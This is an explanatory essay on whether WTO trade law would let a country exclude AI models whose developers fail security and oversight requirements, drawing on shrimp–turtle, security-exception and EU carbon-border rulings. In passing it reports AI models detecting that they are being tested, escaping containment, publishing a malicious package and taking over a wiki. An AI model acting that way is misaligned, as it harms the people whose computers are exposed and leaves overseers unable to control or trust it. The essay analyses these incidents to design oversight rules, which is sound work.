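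For decades it was unclear how far WTO judges could review a country's use of the security exception. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe 2026) traces how panels have ruled on this question since 2019. The first case concerned Russia, which had restricted the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan after its invasion of Crimea. Russia argued that only the country invoking the exception could judge whether it applied. The panel gave Russia wide discretion over its security interests and the action needed to protect them, subject to good faith and a plausible connection between the two. But the panel decided for itself whether there was an emergency, and found that there was.

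In 2020 another panel used the requirement of a plausible connection to reject part of Saudi Arabia's defence. Saudi Arabia had cut its ties with Qatar and made it hard for Qatari companies to enforce their intellectual property rights in Saudi courts. The panel excused those restrictions, but not Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a broadcaster for pirating a Qatari network's programmes, because it could not see how the refusal protected Saudi security.

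In 2022, panels rejected American arguments that national security justified duties on steel and aluminium and a rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". The panel in the Hong Kong case described an emergency as a situation "of the utmost gravity" involving a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. The United States kept the reports from taking effect by appealing to an Appellate Body that had no members left.

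The United States maintains that the security exception is self-judging, so a panel can only note that a country has invoked it. Many of the leading developers are American, and if another country excluded their models on security grounds, the United States would have to argue against its own view or accept the exclusion. The US view would not bind a panel, and Chinese developers could still benefit from China's contrary view that panels may review a security defence.

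The security exception has a large advantage for an importer facing an uncertain danger, because a panel would check whether the importer's concern was plausible and in good faith but would not demand proof that the rule was necessary. The difficulty is fitting the rule into one of the circumstances the exception lists. Jaffe thinks American controls on chip exports would fit best under military supplies, because the Chinese military has obtained such chips, but a civilian's subscription to a foreign chatbot does not supply a military. Another listed circumstance is a breakdown in relations. The risk of an accident at a company in a friendly country is not a breakdown in relations, though a state-backed theft of weights or an attack on a power grid might lead to one. The exception would therefore be a better defence for an emergency order against a particular country's models than for a permanent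 rule that binds every developer.

### Uncertain catastrophe and the 2023 legal appendix

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that governments use trade restrictions to enforce international AI standards. In a short legal appendix, they apply the necessity test to those restrictions. They consider it safe to assume that protection against AI's risks is important enough, and expect this to help justify the burden on trade. They conclude that the restrictions would probably pass the test if they were effective and followed internationally agreed standards.

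They are probably right about importance, since WTO judges have treated protection from asbestos and dengue as vital. The conclusion depends more on the two conditions. An importer would mainly have to prove that a control is effective, which the appendix assumes. Following international standards would show that the importer had not designed its rule to suit local firms. Under the TBT Agreement, a technical regulation that follows a relevant international standard is also presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. But that presumption does not extend to services, and in December 2026 most of the practices in the example rule still had no agreed international standard.

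The measures that Trager and colleagues propose are also broader than the example rule. They would let countries bar goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, which could exclude careful developers along with careless ones. Such a ban would restrict more trade, and a milder alternative would be easier to find.

Uncertainty about AI's most serious risks causes two problems, the first of which is showing that a danger exists. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, only broad agreement that the probability is above zero. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Since the asbestos ruling lets governments rely on respected minority opinion, this evidence is probably enough for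 an importing government to show that a danger exists.

Druzin and colleagues go further and argue that the precautionary principle gives states a duty to act. Under this principle, governments should not wait for certainty when a harm may be irreversible. WTO judges have been cautious about the principle. In a 1998 case about hormones in beef, the Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was part of general international law, and held that it did not override the requirements of the treaty at issue.

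The other problem is showing that the rule would reduce the danger. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI kills a billion people, and that one country's rule removes a thousandth of that chance. In expectation, the rule saves

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 lives.

The example rule would leave 99.9 per cent of the risk in place. Most people would still think 1,000 lives worth some lost trade, but the Appellate Body refused to accept a marginal contribution from Brazil's ban, however ambitious Brazil's aim was. The importing country could reply that the example rule restricts less trade than a ban, and that the seal ruling did not rule out accepting smaller contributions. A more modest aim would be safer, because a single country may be unable to show that its rule makes human extinction much less likely. It has a better chance of showing that the rule reduces the number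 of AI models that break into its companies' computers.

The importing country should state that aim in the law. Panels look at legislative texts and history to identify a measure's purpose, but they also examine how the measure works and are not bound by the government's description.

### Testing the example rule

As in the tyre case, the importing country could argue in steps that some developers will change their practices to have access to its market, that the new practices will make thefts and escapes less likely, and that this will reduce harm to people in the country. It would need evidence for each step. A country with few customers may struggle to prove the first, because a developer can leave its market instead of changing how it trains.

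Requirement (a), tests for dangerous capabilities during training, is the one most naturally connected to protecting life and health. But as drafted, it does not oblige a developer to act on the results, so an exporter could argue that it contributes nothing to that protection. The exporter could also propose testing the finished model as a less restrictive alternative. The importer's best answer is that such tests come too late to prevent harm during training, and that some models can detect when they are being tested. A duty to contain the tests would strengthen the importer's case considerably, since Anthropic found that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its incidents.

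The importer can defend requirement (b), protection of the weights, on grounds of life and health and, for services, public order. Testing the finished model cannot replace this requirement, because theft leaves no trace in the original. Requirement (b) is therefore the strongest of the three against alternatives proposed by the exporter. It is weaker for open-weight models, because guarding the weights achieves nothing once the developer has published them. Security before publication still protects unfinished versions and versions without safeguards, but this benefit is smaller, and the importer would have to justify it separately.

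A government could cite the break-in at Hugging Face to support requirement (c), oversight of internal use, although the rule as drafted would not have applied to the unreleased research model involved. Extending (c) to every large model the developer trains would make it contribute more to the public interest it protects, which could make it easier to defend as necessary. The extension would also loosen the rule's connection with the product, which could make it harder to defend as a product rule. That would matter less under the exceptions, where a panel examines the connection between the measure and the interest it protects.

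An exporter's best alternative to the rule as a whole may be the EU's AI Act, which imposes similar duties without requiring approval before launch. If the Act protects Europeans well enough, the exporter can ask why the importer needs proof in advance. The importer has a good answer for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Its answer is weaker for models that customers use remotely, because the developer can switch off access in a day. The drafter could require approval before release for open-weight models and let developers of remotely used models launch as soon as they have filed their evidence, subject to later inspection and removal.

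## Applying the rule fairly: the shrimp–turtle rulings

In 1998 the United States lost a WTO case over its ban on shrimp caught in ways that drown sea turtles, but in 2001 it won a second case over the same law. Congress had not amended the law in between, but officials had changed how they applied it, and the opening clause mainly concerns how a law is applied. GATS has a nearly identical clause, so the two rulings matter for models used remotely as well as for models inside devices.

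### The turtle law

Shrimp trawlers tow a net, and a turtle caught in it cannot surface to breathe. A turtle excluder device is a grid fitted inside the net. Shrimp pass between the bars, while a turtle slides along them to an opening and escapes. In 1987 the American government required the country's shrimp trawlers to use the device, or to tow for shorter periods, in areas where many turtles were dying. It later required the device almost everywhere that trawlers might meet turtles.

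Congress extended the policy to foreign fleets in November 1989 through Section 609. The law required the State Department to start negotiating turtle treaties "as soon as possible". It also banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that might harm turtles, unless the United States had certified the country of origin. A country could qualify if its fishing posed no threat to turtles, for instance because none lived in its waters. Otherwise, it needed a turtle-protection programme and a rate of accidental turtle catch comparable to those of the United States.

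At first the State Department applied the law only to 14 countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic, and gave them three years to require the device. Environmental groups sued. On 29 December 1995 the US Court of International Trade held that nothing in the law limited it to that region, and ordered the department to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996. The department asked for more time, but the court refused, so fleets in Asia had four months to comply.

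The department then tried to admit shrimp from uncertified countries if the exporter declared that the boat had used the device. The court rejected this on 8 October 1996, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand took the United States to the WTO the same day. The WTO's *Minutes of Meeting* (1998) record Malaysia's delegate telling other members that the country's exports of wild-caught shrimp had ceased when the ban took effect in May 1996.

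### From a blanket objection to a two-stage test

The United States did not seriously dispute that an import ban breached Article XI, and relied on the general exceptions. In May 1998 the panel rejected that defence in very broad terms. It reasoned that if one member could make market access depend on other countries' conservation policies, every member could. Exporters would then face conflicting demands for the same product, and the trading system would break down. The panel concluded that the opening clause ruled out such measures whatever their environmental purpose.

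The Appellate Body reversed this reasoning in its report of October 1998. It observed that making access depend on policies the importer prescribes may be "a common aspect" of measures that the exceptions cover, and that most of the exceptions would be useless if this alone disqualified a measure. The 1994 tuna panel's objection to forcing policy changes abroad is therefore no longer an automatic bar to rules on AI training.

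The Appellate Body also insisted that judges first ask whether the measure, as designed, fits one of the listed exceptions, and only then whether the country applies it in a way that the opening clause allows. The order matters because the clause exists to prevent abuse of the exceptions, and judges cannot tell whether a country is abusing an exception until they know which one it is using and for what.

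The American law passed the first stage under the conservation exception, which the example rule cannot use. The complainants had argued that "exhaustible natural resources" meant resources such as minerals, since animals reproduce. The Appellate Body replied that species can die out, and that judges should read words from the 1940s in light of current environmental concerns. It accepted the law's design because the ban exempted farmed shrimp, shrimp caught by traditional small-scale methods and shrimp from waters without turtles, and because American trawlers had to use the device too.

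The Appellate Body also found a "sufficient nexus" between the turtles and the United States, because all five species that the law protected were known to occur in American waters, although nobody claimed that every population swam there. It declined to decide whether the exception requires such a link.

At the second stage, a measure breaks the rule against discrimination if its application discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail. These may be two exporters, or an exporter and the importer. Identical treatment can also be discriminatory if officials never ask whether their requirements suit a country whose conditions are different. The United States argued that a genuine conservation purpose justified the differences in treatment. The Appellate Body answered that it had already considered the purpose at the first stage, and that a good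 purpose does not guarantee fair application.

### What the United States did wrong

Section 609 required a "comparable" programme, which allowed for other ways of saving turtles. The State Department's 1996 guidelines removed most of that flexibility. Officials were supposed to consider a country's other conservation measures, but in practice they checked only whether it required the device, with the same narrow exceptions as American law. At the hearing the United States said that "we know of only one way of effectively protecting sea turtles". The Appellate Body accepted that a government may impose a uniform standard on its own citizens, but ruled that it may not use an embargo to make other countries adopt essentially the same programme without considering their different conditions.

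The ban also kept out shrimp caught with the device in an uncertified country's waters. Refusing such shrimp did not protect turtles. The judges took the refusal as a sign that the United States cared more about getting foreign governments to copy its regulations than about how crews fished.

Congress had told the State Department to negotiate, and it did so with neighbouring countries. Negotiators finished the Inter-American Convention on sea turtles in September 1996, and five countries besides the United States signed it. The department did not propose an agreement to the four complainants until after that, months into the ban, and even then it seems only to have exchanged documents with them. The convention weakened the American defence because it showed that negotiation could work.

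The United States had given the 14 countries three years to comply and later countries only four months, which also counted against it. It replied that the device had improved, so later countries needed less time. The Appellate Body pointed out that governments still had to pass regulations, set up enforcement and equip their fleets, and India alone estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The United States could not blame its court for the shorter deadline, because a country is responsible for every branch of its government, including the judiciary. American officials had also worked much harder to pass the technology on to the 14 countries than to anyone else.

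Finally, the Appellate Body criticized the procedure, calling it "singularly informal and casual". An applicant country had no formal chance to be heard or to answer arguments against it. Officials gave no written reasons and offered no appeal. They did not notify a country when they refused it, so it had to find out by seeing that its name was missing from the published list. Australia, Pakistan and Tunisia were among the countries refused.

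The Appellate Body relied on several of these faults together in calling the discrimination unjustifiable, and it also found the rigid standard and the poor procedure arbitrary. It did not say which faults would have been enough on their own. It described the balance between an importer's right to use an exception and other members' trading rights as a line that moves with the kind of measure and the facts of the case. A drafter therefore cannot safely keep any of the faults because it seems minor.

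The judges upheld the statute and objected only to how officials carried it out. The legal scholar Howard Chang therefore saw the ruling as a significant step towards accepting environmental trade measures. His reading was more accurate than that of many environmentalists, who saw only the defeat. *United States—Shrimp* (Musto and Redgwell, 2017) describes hundreds of people marching through Seattle in turtle costumes during the WTO's conference there in November 1999.

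### The revised guidelines and Malaysia's challenge

The United States kept the ban and issued new guidelines in July 1999. A country could now obtain certification without requiring the device if it enforced a programme "comparably effective" in protecting turtles from shrimp trawling. Officials had to take full account of differences in fishing conditions and of other measures, such as protecting nesting beaches. If a country seemed likely to fail certification, officials would explain why, suggest how to fix the problems and invite it to send more information. The guidelines also allowed imports of shrimp caught with the device in uncertified countries.

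Malaysia went back to the WTO in October 2000, arguing that the ban should have ended. Its main objection was that the United States had tried to negotiate a treaty with Asian countries but had not concluded one. Malaysia complained that under the panel's approach, any member could offer talks on its own standards, wait for the talks to fail and then impose those standards anyway. According to IATP, an American policy institute, Malaysia called this an "absurd situation".

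The Appellate Body disagreed in its second report, of October 2001. It reasoned that if the United States had to conclude a treaty first, any country in the talks could veto the measure by refusing to sign. The United States had to put comparable effort, resources and energy into each set of negotiations, but it could not promise identical results. By then it had sent draft elements of a treaty to governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia, taken part in conferences in Malaysia and Australia, and helped to pay for the talks. The talks produced a memorandum of understanding, which took effect in September 2001.

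Malaysia also argued that the guidelines ignored its circumstances. Its boats caught shrimp only incidentally, while trawling for fish. The Appellate Body replied that a measure must be flexible enough to account for conditions in any exporting country but need not contain a special provision for each country. Malaysia had never applied for certification, so nobody could know how officials would have treated it.

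Most importantly, the Appellate Body accepted that an importer may require a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to its own. The exporting country is then free to choose its methods, but the importer does not have to accept a worse result. The ban was lawful as long as its conditions were met, in particular continuing good-faith efforts to reach an agreement.

### Wording for the example rule

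The example rule applies to each developer based on its own conduct, which avoids one of the American mistakes. It has no provisions for transition periods, hearings or negotiations. Leaving these to officials is risky, since the guidelines for Section 609 left out the flexibility that Congress had written into it.

| American fault | Wording that would repeat it | Wording that would avoid it |
|---|---|---|
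| Requiring essentially the same programme as at home | "The developer must follow the security manual that domestic developers use." | "The developer may use any method that is comparable in effectiveness to the published benchmark." |
| Barring shrimp caught with the device if the country was uncertified | "No developer may offer a model trained in a country that the minister has not approved." | "A developer that meets (a), (b) and (c) may offer its model, whatever its home country's law." |
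| Negotiating seriously with some exporters only | "The minister may negotiate recognition agreements with allied governments." | "The minister must make comparable efforts to negotiate with every government whose developers this rule covers." |
| Giving some countries three years and others four months | "Developers in partner countries have three years to comply. All others have four months." | "Every developer has 18 months from publication to comply." |
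| Helping some countries more than others | "The safety institute will help domestic and partner-country developers to prepare." | "The safety institute must offer every applicant equivalent help." |
| Deciding without a hearing, reasons or an appeal | "The minister will publish a list of approved models." | "Before refusing a model, the regulator must give its reasons and consider the developer's reply. The developer may appeal to a court." |

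"Comparable in effectiveness" is harder to apply to AI than to shrimp. Biologists can count the turtles a net catches with and without the device and compare the result with the effect of a closed fishing season. There is no agreed count for escaped models or for thefts that did not happen. Suppose a domestic developer holds every new model for 24 hours of review before staff may use it widely, while a foreign developer has no waiting period but watches every action live. An official comparing the two for effectiveness will rely largely on judgment and may trust the familiar method. The benchmark should therefore describe a test that either developer could take, such as whether staff detect and stop a simulated escape within a stated time. Applicants have a greater need for written reasons and an appeal when effectiveness is hard to measure.

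Setting one date for everybody may still be unfair. A shrimp crew can fit a new grid between voyages, but a developer cannot run mid-training tests on a model once its training has finished. If domestic law already required such tests, local developers would have the records when the example rule took effect, while careful foreign developers might not. The drafter could apply requirement (a) only to training runs that begin after publication, and accept other evidence for older models. The date should also be set in the statute, because a court overturned the more lenient timetable that the American department had set without support in its own statute.

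Helping all developers equally can create a security problem, because a government's best tests for weapons knowledge may contain weapons knowledge. The government may be willing to share them only with developers it trusts, which would resemble the unequal transfer of the turtle device. Government staff could instead run the secret tests for applicants that cannot receive them, on the same terms for all, or the regulator could accept a developer's own tests if they measured the same thing. Secrecy also makes it harder to meet the duty to give reasons, for example when officials know of a theft only from intelligence. In that case, a judge might see the full file while the developer received a summary.

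Lawyers disagree about how far an importer must negotiate. Howse (2002), in *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case*, argues that the opening clause contains no separate duty to negotiate. On his reading, the United States was at fault for treating the Asian complainants worse than its neighbours, and owed them only talks as serious as those it had already held with others. An importer that negotiated with nobody would then be safer than one that negotiated with only some countries. His reading fits the word "discrimination" well, but the Appellate Body also stressed that protecting migratory turtles requires cooperation among many countries, and in 2001 it upheld a finding that depended on continuing efforts to negotiate. Since runaway models also cross borders, an importer of AI would be unwise to rely on having negotiated with nobody. Inviting other governments to talks takes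 little effort, and under the 2001 ruling they cannot block the rule by declining.

In 1998 the Appellate Body remarked that most of the exceptions would be useless if they could not cover measures tied to exporting countries' policies. Howse also suspects that it assumed even-handed rules about how producers work do not breach GATT in the first place, and so rarely need an exception. If he is right, that would help the example rule, because a rule based on developers' practices would be much easier to defend than one based on countries' policies. But the remark is weak support for such a broad conclusion, and the shrimp–turtle judges never had to rule on the point.

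### The link to harm abroad

The American government could point to turtles in its own waters, whose regular migration biologists can track. A country defending the example rule would have to point to the risk that a stolen model will be used against it. Thieves who copy a model's weights in California might use them against a bank in Lisbon or Lima, or sell them to someone who never uses them.

The AI link is closer in another respect. The turtles were drowning near other countries' coasts, and the United States claimed an interest because some of them, or others of their species, visited American waters. A country importing AI would be protecting people and computers that are always inside its borders, and only the carelessness would happen abroad. If the exceptions do have a territorial limit, protecting a country's own hospitals and payment systems should fall within it. The remaining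 question is how likely the carelessness is to cause harm in the importing country, which is a matter of evidence.

There is now some evidence linking escaped models to importing countries. A Claude model put a malicious package on the public Python registry, and any connected computer in the world could have been among those that ran it. The wiki that OpenAI's agents took over gives Germany a link much like the one the United States had to turtles in its own waters, even without proven harm. A country where no such incident has occurred could argue that its computers use the same registry and are exposed in the same way. The 1998 ruling helps that argument because the Appellate Body did not require every turtle population to visit the United States.

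The case is weaker for stolen weights. An importer would need evidence that capable thieves are trying to steal them, that a copied model could do serious damage, and that targets in its own territory are plausible. The asbestos ruling confirmed that governments may act on risks, but Canada's asbestos was already in French buildings. An importer could strengthen its case by limiting requirement (b) to models shown to be able to break into networks or help with weapons, since the theft of a harmless model endangers nobody in the importing country.

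Some purposes would have hardly any link to the importing country. If it defended requirement (c) as protection for the foreign developer's own staff, or for customers in third countries, it would be asking judges to answer the question they left open in 1998. Howse thinks this question hardly matters for conservation measures, because the conservation exception applies only if the country also restricts its own production or consumption, which shows that its concern is genuine. But the exceptions for life, health and public order contain no such condition. An importer with large AI developers of its own can still offer the same reassurance by binding them too, but a country without any lacks that option and would do better to base its defence on harm within its own territory.

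### Pressure on poorer countries

The four complainants won in 1998 but objected strongly to the Appellate Body's reasoning, according to the minutes of the meeting that adopted the reports. Thailand argued that the Appellate Body had given members a right to discriminate by production method that nobody had negotiated, and predicted "explosive growth" in environmental and perhaps labour measures. Pakistan thought the ruling would invite more unilateral action. India objected that reading old words in the light of "contemporary concerns" changed the treaty's meaning, and that only the members may do that. The Appellate Body had cited the WTO agreement's preamble on sustainable development. India pointed out that the preamble's next paragraph calls for efforts to secure developing countries a share of growing trade, and hoped that this would influence future rulings too.

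The foreword to Srivastava and Ahuja's *Mainstreaming environment through jurisprudence* (2002), an Indian study of the dispute, warned that such precedents harm developing countries, which lack the money and expertise to argue their cases well. Thailand and India were also angry that the Appellate Body had accepted written arguments from environmental groups, which India saw as belonging to the major trading powers. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, whom Howse quotes, thought the judges had given in to pressure from such groups and had "essentially made law" to the disadvantage of developing countries.

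Howse replies that the judges had little choice. The exceptions do not expressly forbid measures aimed at other countries' policies, and panels had clearly read such a ban into them only in the tuna reports, which never took effect. Judges may not add to members' obligations, so they could hardly have invented a ban. Leaving the matter to diplomats would not have been neutral, because either answer would have strengthened one side in later talks. He adds that the opening clause is a real restraint, since the complainants obtained flexibility, a fair procedure and serious negotiations by going to court. The WTO makes a similar point in its guide for the public, where it says the United States lost because it discriminated between members, not because it protected turtles.

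An Indian commentary, India Environment Portal's *Turtles shrimp and a ban*, denied that the United States had any right to impose its laws on others, but also called the Indian government hypocritical for fighting the case while trawlers off Orissa killed Olive Ridley turtles. India itself could have required turtle excluder devices, and American environmentalists had suggested that their government would supply them free.

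Howse is persuasive about the text, but he does not resolve the complaint about power. Under "comparable in effectiveness", the exporter chooses the method, but the importer still sets the level of protection and decides who has reached it. Only a country with a large market can use this to press exporters to change their practices. If Pakistan had banned American goods on equally principled grounds, few American exporters would have changed anything. The 2001 compliance panel thought it reasonable to expect more diplomatic effort from the United States because of its wealth and influence, but the Appellate Body disagreed, holding that good faith binds all members equally.

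For AI the balance of power is different, at least for now. Most developers that train models above the example rule's threshold are American or Chinese, and their governments have plenty of lawyers. Small importers are the most likely to feel pressure, and may hesitate to exclude a model from a much larger trading partner. But training is getting cheaper, and a fixed threshold will eventually cover developers in poorer countries that can afford the computing but not a specialised security team. Meeting the same benchmark would take a larger share of their budgets than of OpenAI's. To avoid the accusation the four complainants made, an importer could pay for these developers' independent security tests, which would help them more than another round of consultations.

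## Charging instead of banning: the EU carbon border mechanism

An importing country can also let a product in and charge for the harm its production causes, as the EU has begun to do with carbon. European steelworks must hand over a permit, called an allowance, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and can trade these permits in the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS). Many foreign steelworks have no such cost. If buyers switched to their steel, emissions would move abroad instead of falling, which economists call carbon leakage. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) therefore makes importers pay a similar price for the emissions from making certain goods.

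Clean and dirty mills can make identical steel, so CBAM is based on a non-product-related production method. It also restricts trade less than exclusion does, so an exporter challenging the example rule could propose a charge as an alternative. The importer would then have to explain why a charge would not work for AI.

### From the steelworks to the certificate

The mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity (Balkan Green Energy News, 2026). A company that imports no more than 50 tonnes of these goods a year is exempt, but the exemption does not apply to hydrogen or electricity. The Commission expected this threshold to exempt about 90 per cent of importers while still covering about 99 per cent of the emissions. Larger importers need authorisation from a national authority. The importer owes the charge, but the amount depends on data that only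 the foreign producer has.

The producer adds up the greenhouse gases emitted in making the goods, including those from certain inputs such as pig iron, and divides the total by its output. Steel and aluminium producers count only direct emissions, while cement and fertiliser producers also count emissions from generating the electricity their plants used. An independent accredited verifier then checks the figures. In July 2026 there were too few verifiers to meet demand, according to SMM's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags*.

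An importer without verified figures must use default values, which the Commission sets for each product and country of origin. These values include a mark-up because a plant may be dirtier than its country's average, as the National Law Review explains. For steel, the mark-up is 10 per cent in 2026 and reaches 30 per cent in 2028.

The importer pays by buying certificates and surrendering one for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Each certificate costs the average price at the EU's allowance auctions, under the method in the European Commission's *Price of CBAM certificates*. The price was €75.36 for goods imported in the first quarter of 2026. Crane (2026) reports in *SKDM’de üçüncü çeyrek fiyatı 82,32 euro* that it had risen to €82.32 by the third quarter.

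Two deductions reduce the number of certificates importers need. The first matches the free allowances that European producers still receive. It is based on a benchmark for each product, multiplied by a "CBAM factor" of 97.5 per cent in 2026. Under current law, this factor falls to zero by 2034 as the free allowances end.

The other deduction is for carbon prices already paid abroad. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, reports that the EU recognises pricing schemes in China, India, South Korea, Turkey, the United Kingdom and several other countries. A scheme must bind producers and apply to goods sold at home as well as exports. The importer can deduct only what the producer effectively paid, after any free allowances, rebates or other compensation.

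As of December 2026, importers are accruing this liability but have not yet bought any certificates. Sales begin on 1 February 2027, and importers must declare their 2026 imports and surrender the certificates by 30 September (Silva 2026, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*). An importer that surrenders too few certificates faces a penalty of €100 for each tonne of emissions left uncovered (Mondaq, *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price*).

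### A shipment of Indian steel

Suppose an Italian company imported 1,000 tonnes of hot-rolled coil, a basic sheet steel, from India in August 2026. The mill used a blast furnace and supplied no verified emissions data. The formula in EUROMETAL's *European Commission provides critical CBAM cost component* amounts to this:

certificates per tonne of steel = embedded emissions − (benchmark × CBAM factor) − credit for carbon prices paid abroad

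India's default for this steel is 4.28 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne, according to GreenSutra's *What default values apply to Indian steel exports under CBAM?*. The benchmark for blast-furnace coil is 1.370, one of the final values reported in EUROMETAL's *EU Commission finalizes CBAM benchmarks, default values ahead of January 2026 launch*. Assuming no credit for an Indian carbon price, the calculation is:

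Emissions with the 10 per cent mark-up: 4.28 × 1.10 = 4.708

Deduction for free allowances: 1.370 × 0.975 = 1.336

Certificates per tonne of steel: 4.708 − 1.336 = 3.372

Charge on the shipment: 3.372 × 1,000 × €82.32 ≈ €277,600

That is about €278 per tonne. McCloskey's *Provisional CBAM calculation values pass committee vote* gives a similar estimate for a real cargo of Indian coil, sold in December 2025 for about €430 per tonne. On default values, the charge would be about €270 per tonne, or almost €13.5 million in total.

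If a verifier confirmed that the mill emitted only 2.3 tonnes per tonne of steel, and the deduction for free allowances stayed about the same, the charge would fall to roughly €79,400. The importer would save nearly €200,000 on one modest shipment, so it has a strong reason to press the mill for evidence. The EU does not have to send inspectors to India or compel anyone there to answer questions.

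The charge could rise to about €458 per tonne, more than the steel in McCloskey's example cost, if the default value and certificate price stayed the same but the 30 per cent mark-up applied and free allowances ended. This may not happen on schedule, because the Commission must reassess the default values by December 2027 and proposed in July 2026 to increase free allowances. In *EU ETS amendments*, Neder (2026) criticises that proposal for weakening the carbon market.

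### Whether the charge is lawful

Article II of GATT allows an import charge equivalent to an internal tax on the like domestic product, or on something used to make it. The 1991 tuna panel's distinction between taxes on products and other taxes is therefore relevant to CBAM. CBAM's defenders can argue that European steel already bears the carbon price and that imports should bear it too.

Critics can reply that the ETS is a market in permits rather than a tax, and that emissions are not an ingredient of steel. The EU's Court of Justice lent some support to the first objection in 2011, when it held in a case about airlines that the ETS was not a tax or charge on fuel. If CBAM is an ordinary import charge, it is unlawful wherever it raises the total charge on a product above the maximum duty that the EU has promised other WTO members. The EU could avoid this by presenting CBAM as an internal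 regulation enforced at the border, but it would then have to show that CBAM treats imports no less favourably than European goods.

On that point, the mechanism's overall design gives the EU a good argument. European and foreign producers face the same carbon price, and the EU reduces the charge on imports to account for the free allowances that European producers still receive. The mark-up on default values is harder to defend, because European producers pay for their measured emissions with no mark-up.

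CBAM may also conflict with the duty to treat all foreign suppliers equally, because two identical coils from different countries can carry different charges if one country has a higher default value or a recognised carbon price. The EU argues that CBAM targets companies rather than countries, since any producer can replace the default with its own verified data. This argument is weaker while verifiers are scarce.

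If CBAM breaches one of these duties, the EU can rely on the exception for conserving natural resources. It would have to show that CBAM serves the climate and not only European steelmakers. *The International Law Reading of the EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* describes CBAM's main purpose as preventing carbon leakage in support of the Paris climate agreement. Preventing leakage also protects European producers from cheaper competitors, so opponents can call it protectionism.

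### Russia's complaint

Russia asked the EU for consultations in May 2025 and later asked the WTO for a panel. The EU objected in July 2026, but a second request succeeds automatically (dpa-AFX, *WTO prüft Russlands Vorwürfe gegen EU-Handelsregeln*, 2026). The WTO established the panel on 25 September. Thailand and 17 other members reserved the right to take part as third parties (bangkokbiznews, *‘รัสเซีย’เปิดศึกกติกาคาร์บอน‘ยุโรป ’ WTOสั่งสอบ‘CBAM–ระบบ ETS’*, 2026).

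Russia objects to nearly every part of the mechanism. Squire Patton Boggs' *Russia Brings WTO Claims Against CBAM and Other Countries Express Serious Concerns* lists objections to how importers calculate emissions, the default values, the verification requirements and the gradual end of free allowances. In a statement published by the state news site Vesti, Russia's economy ministry called CBAM discriminatory and accused the EU of using environmental policy to give its producers an artificial advantage.

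Russia also claims that free allowances are an illegal export subsidy. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, explains that an industry qualifies for them partly based on how much it trades, including its exports. But imports count too, so an industry could qualify while exporting very little. This makes the claim look weaker, although the panel must still decide whether the allowances are a subsidy and how far they depend on exports. A government that charged foreign developers for poor security while paying for its own developers' security would invite a similar complaint.

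The EU told other WTO members that CBAM is even-handed and complies with the organization's rules, according to EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026*. It also said that Russia cannot expect WTO rules to improve its access to the EU market while waging war on Ukraine. The EU will still take part in the panel proceedings Russia requested because it supports the trading system, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026).

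A Russian victory might therefore change little for Russian steel, and either side could block the report by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The panel's reasoning would matter more to everyone else. A finding that the EU may charge for emissions that leave no trace in the steel would support other rules on production methods. If the panel faulted only the default values or verification, the EU would lose because of how it runs a defensible policy, as importers have in earlier disputes.

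### Who bears the cost

Brazil, South Africa, India and China have opposed carbon border charges since before the EU adopted CBAM. In April 2021 their environment ministers jointly called such charges discriminatory and contrary to the UN climate treaties' principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". Under this principle, all countries should act on climate change, but rich countries should do more because they have emitted more and can afford more. Under CBAM, a tonne of emissions costs the same whether it comes from India or Germany.

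The European importer pays the charge, but it can demand a lower price from the foreign mill. The revenue stays in Europe, and the CBAM regulation does not set it aside for poorer exporting countries. Verification also costs a small mill more per tonne than a large one, and a mill that cannot afford it has to accept the default value, which can be expensive, as in the coil example.

The EU can answer that cleaner producers pay less wherever they are. If an exporting country taxes carbon itself, the importer can deduct that tax from the CBAM charge, so the exporting country keeps the revenue. But CBAM gives credit only for certain kinds of policy. If a government shuts its dirtiest furnaces by law, importers get no deduction for that policy, though the lower emissions of the remaining mills do reduce the charge. South Africa has taxed carbon since 2019 but gives companies large tax-free allowances,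 and the EU credits only the tax they still pay after those allowances.

The EU argues persuasively that the charge gives producers an incentive to cut emissions, but it does not explain why Europe should keep the money. The EU could send the revenue to the poorer countries whose exports it charges, or pay for verification there, without weakening that incentive.

### Parts that could carry over to AI

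The carbon border mechanism can exempt small importers because half as much steel causes about half the emissions. The same exemption would be risky for AI, because thieves who steal a model's weights can do the same damage however few customers the developer has in the importing country. An AI exemption should therefore depend on what the model can do.

CBAM also depends on having an importer that the authorities can reach. A phone with a built-in model has one, but a customer who subscribes to a remote model buys directly from the foreign developer. The importing country could require the developer to appoint a local representative, as the EU's AI Act already does, and hold that representative responsible for fees and paperwork. An open-weight model may have no local seller.

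Default values would be useful even without a charge. If an importing country required stronger protection for models that can break into computer networks, it could presume that a model has this ability and apply the strictest requirements until the developer supplied test results showing otherwise. The burden of proof would then fall on the party with the evidence, as it does in the steel example. The EU's country-by-country defaults would be a poor template, because there is no national average for how well developers guard their weights. Assuming that every Chinese developer is careless would also invite a claim of unequal treatment.

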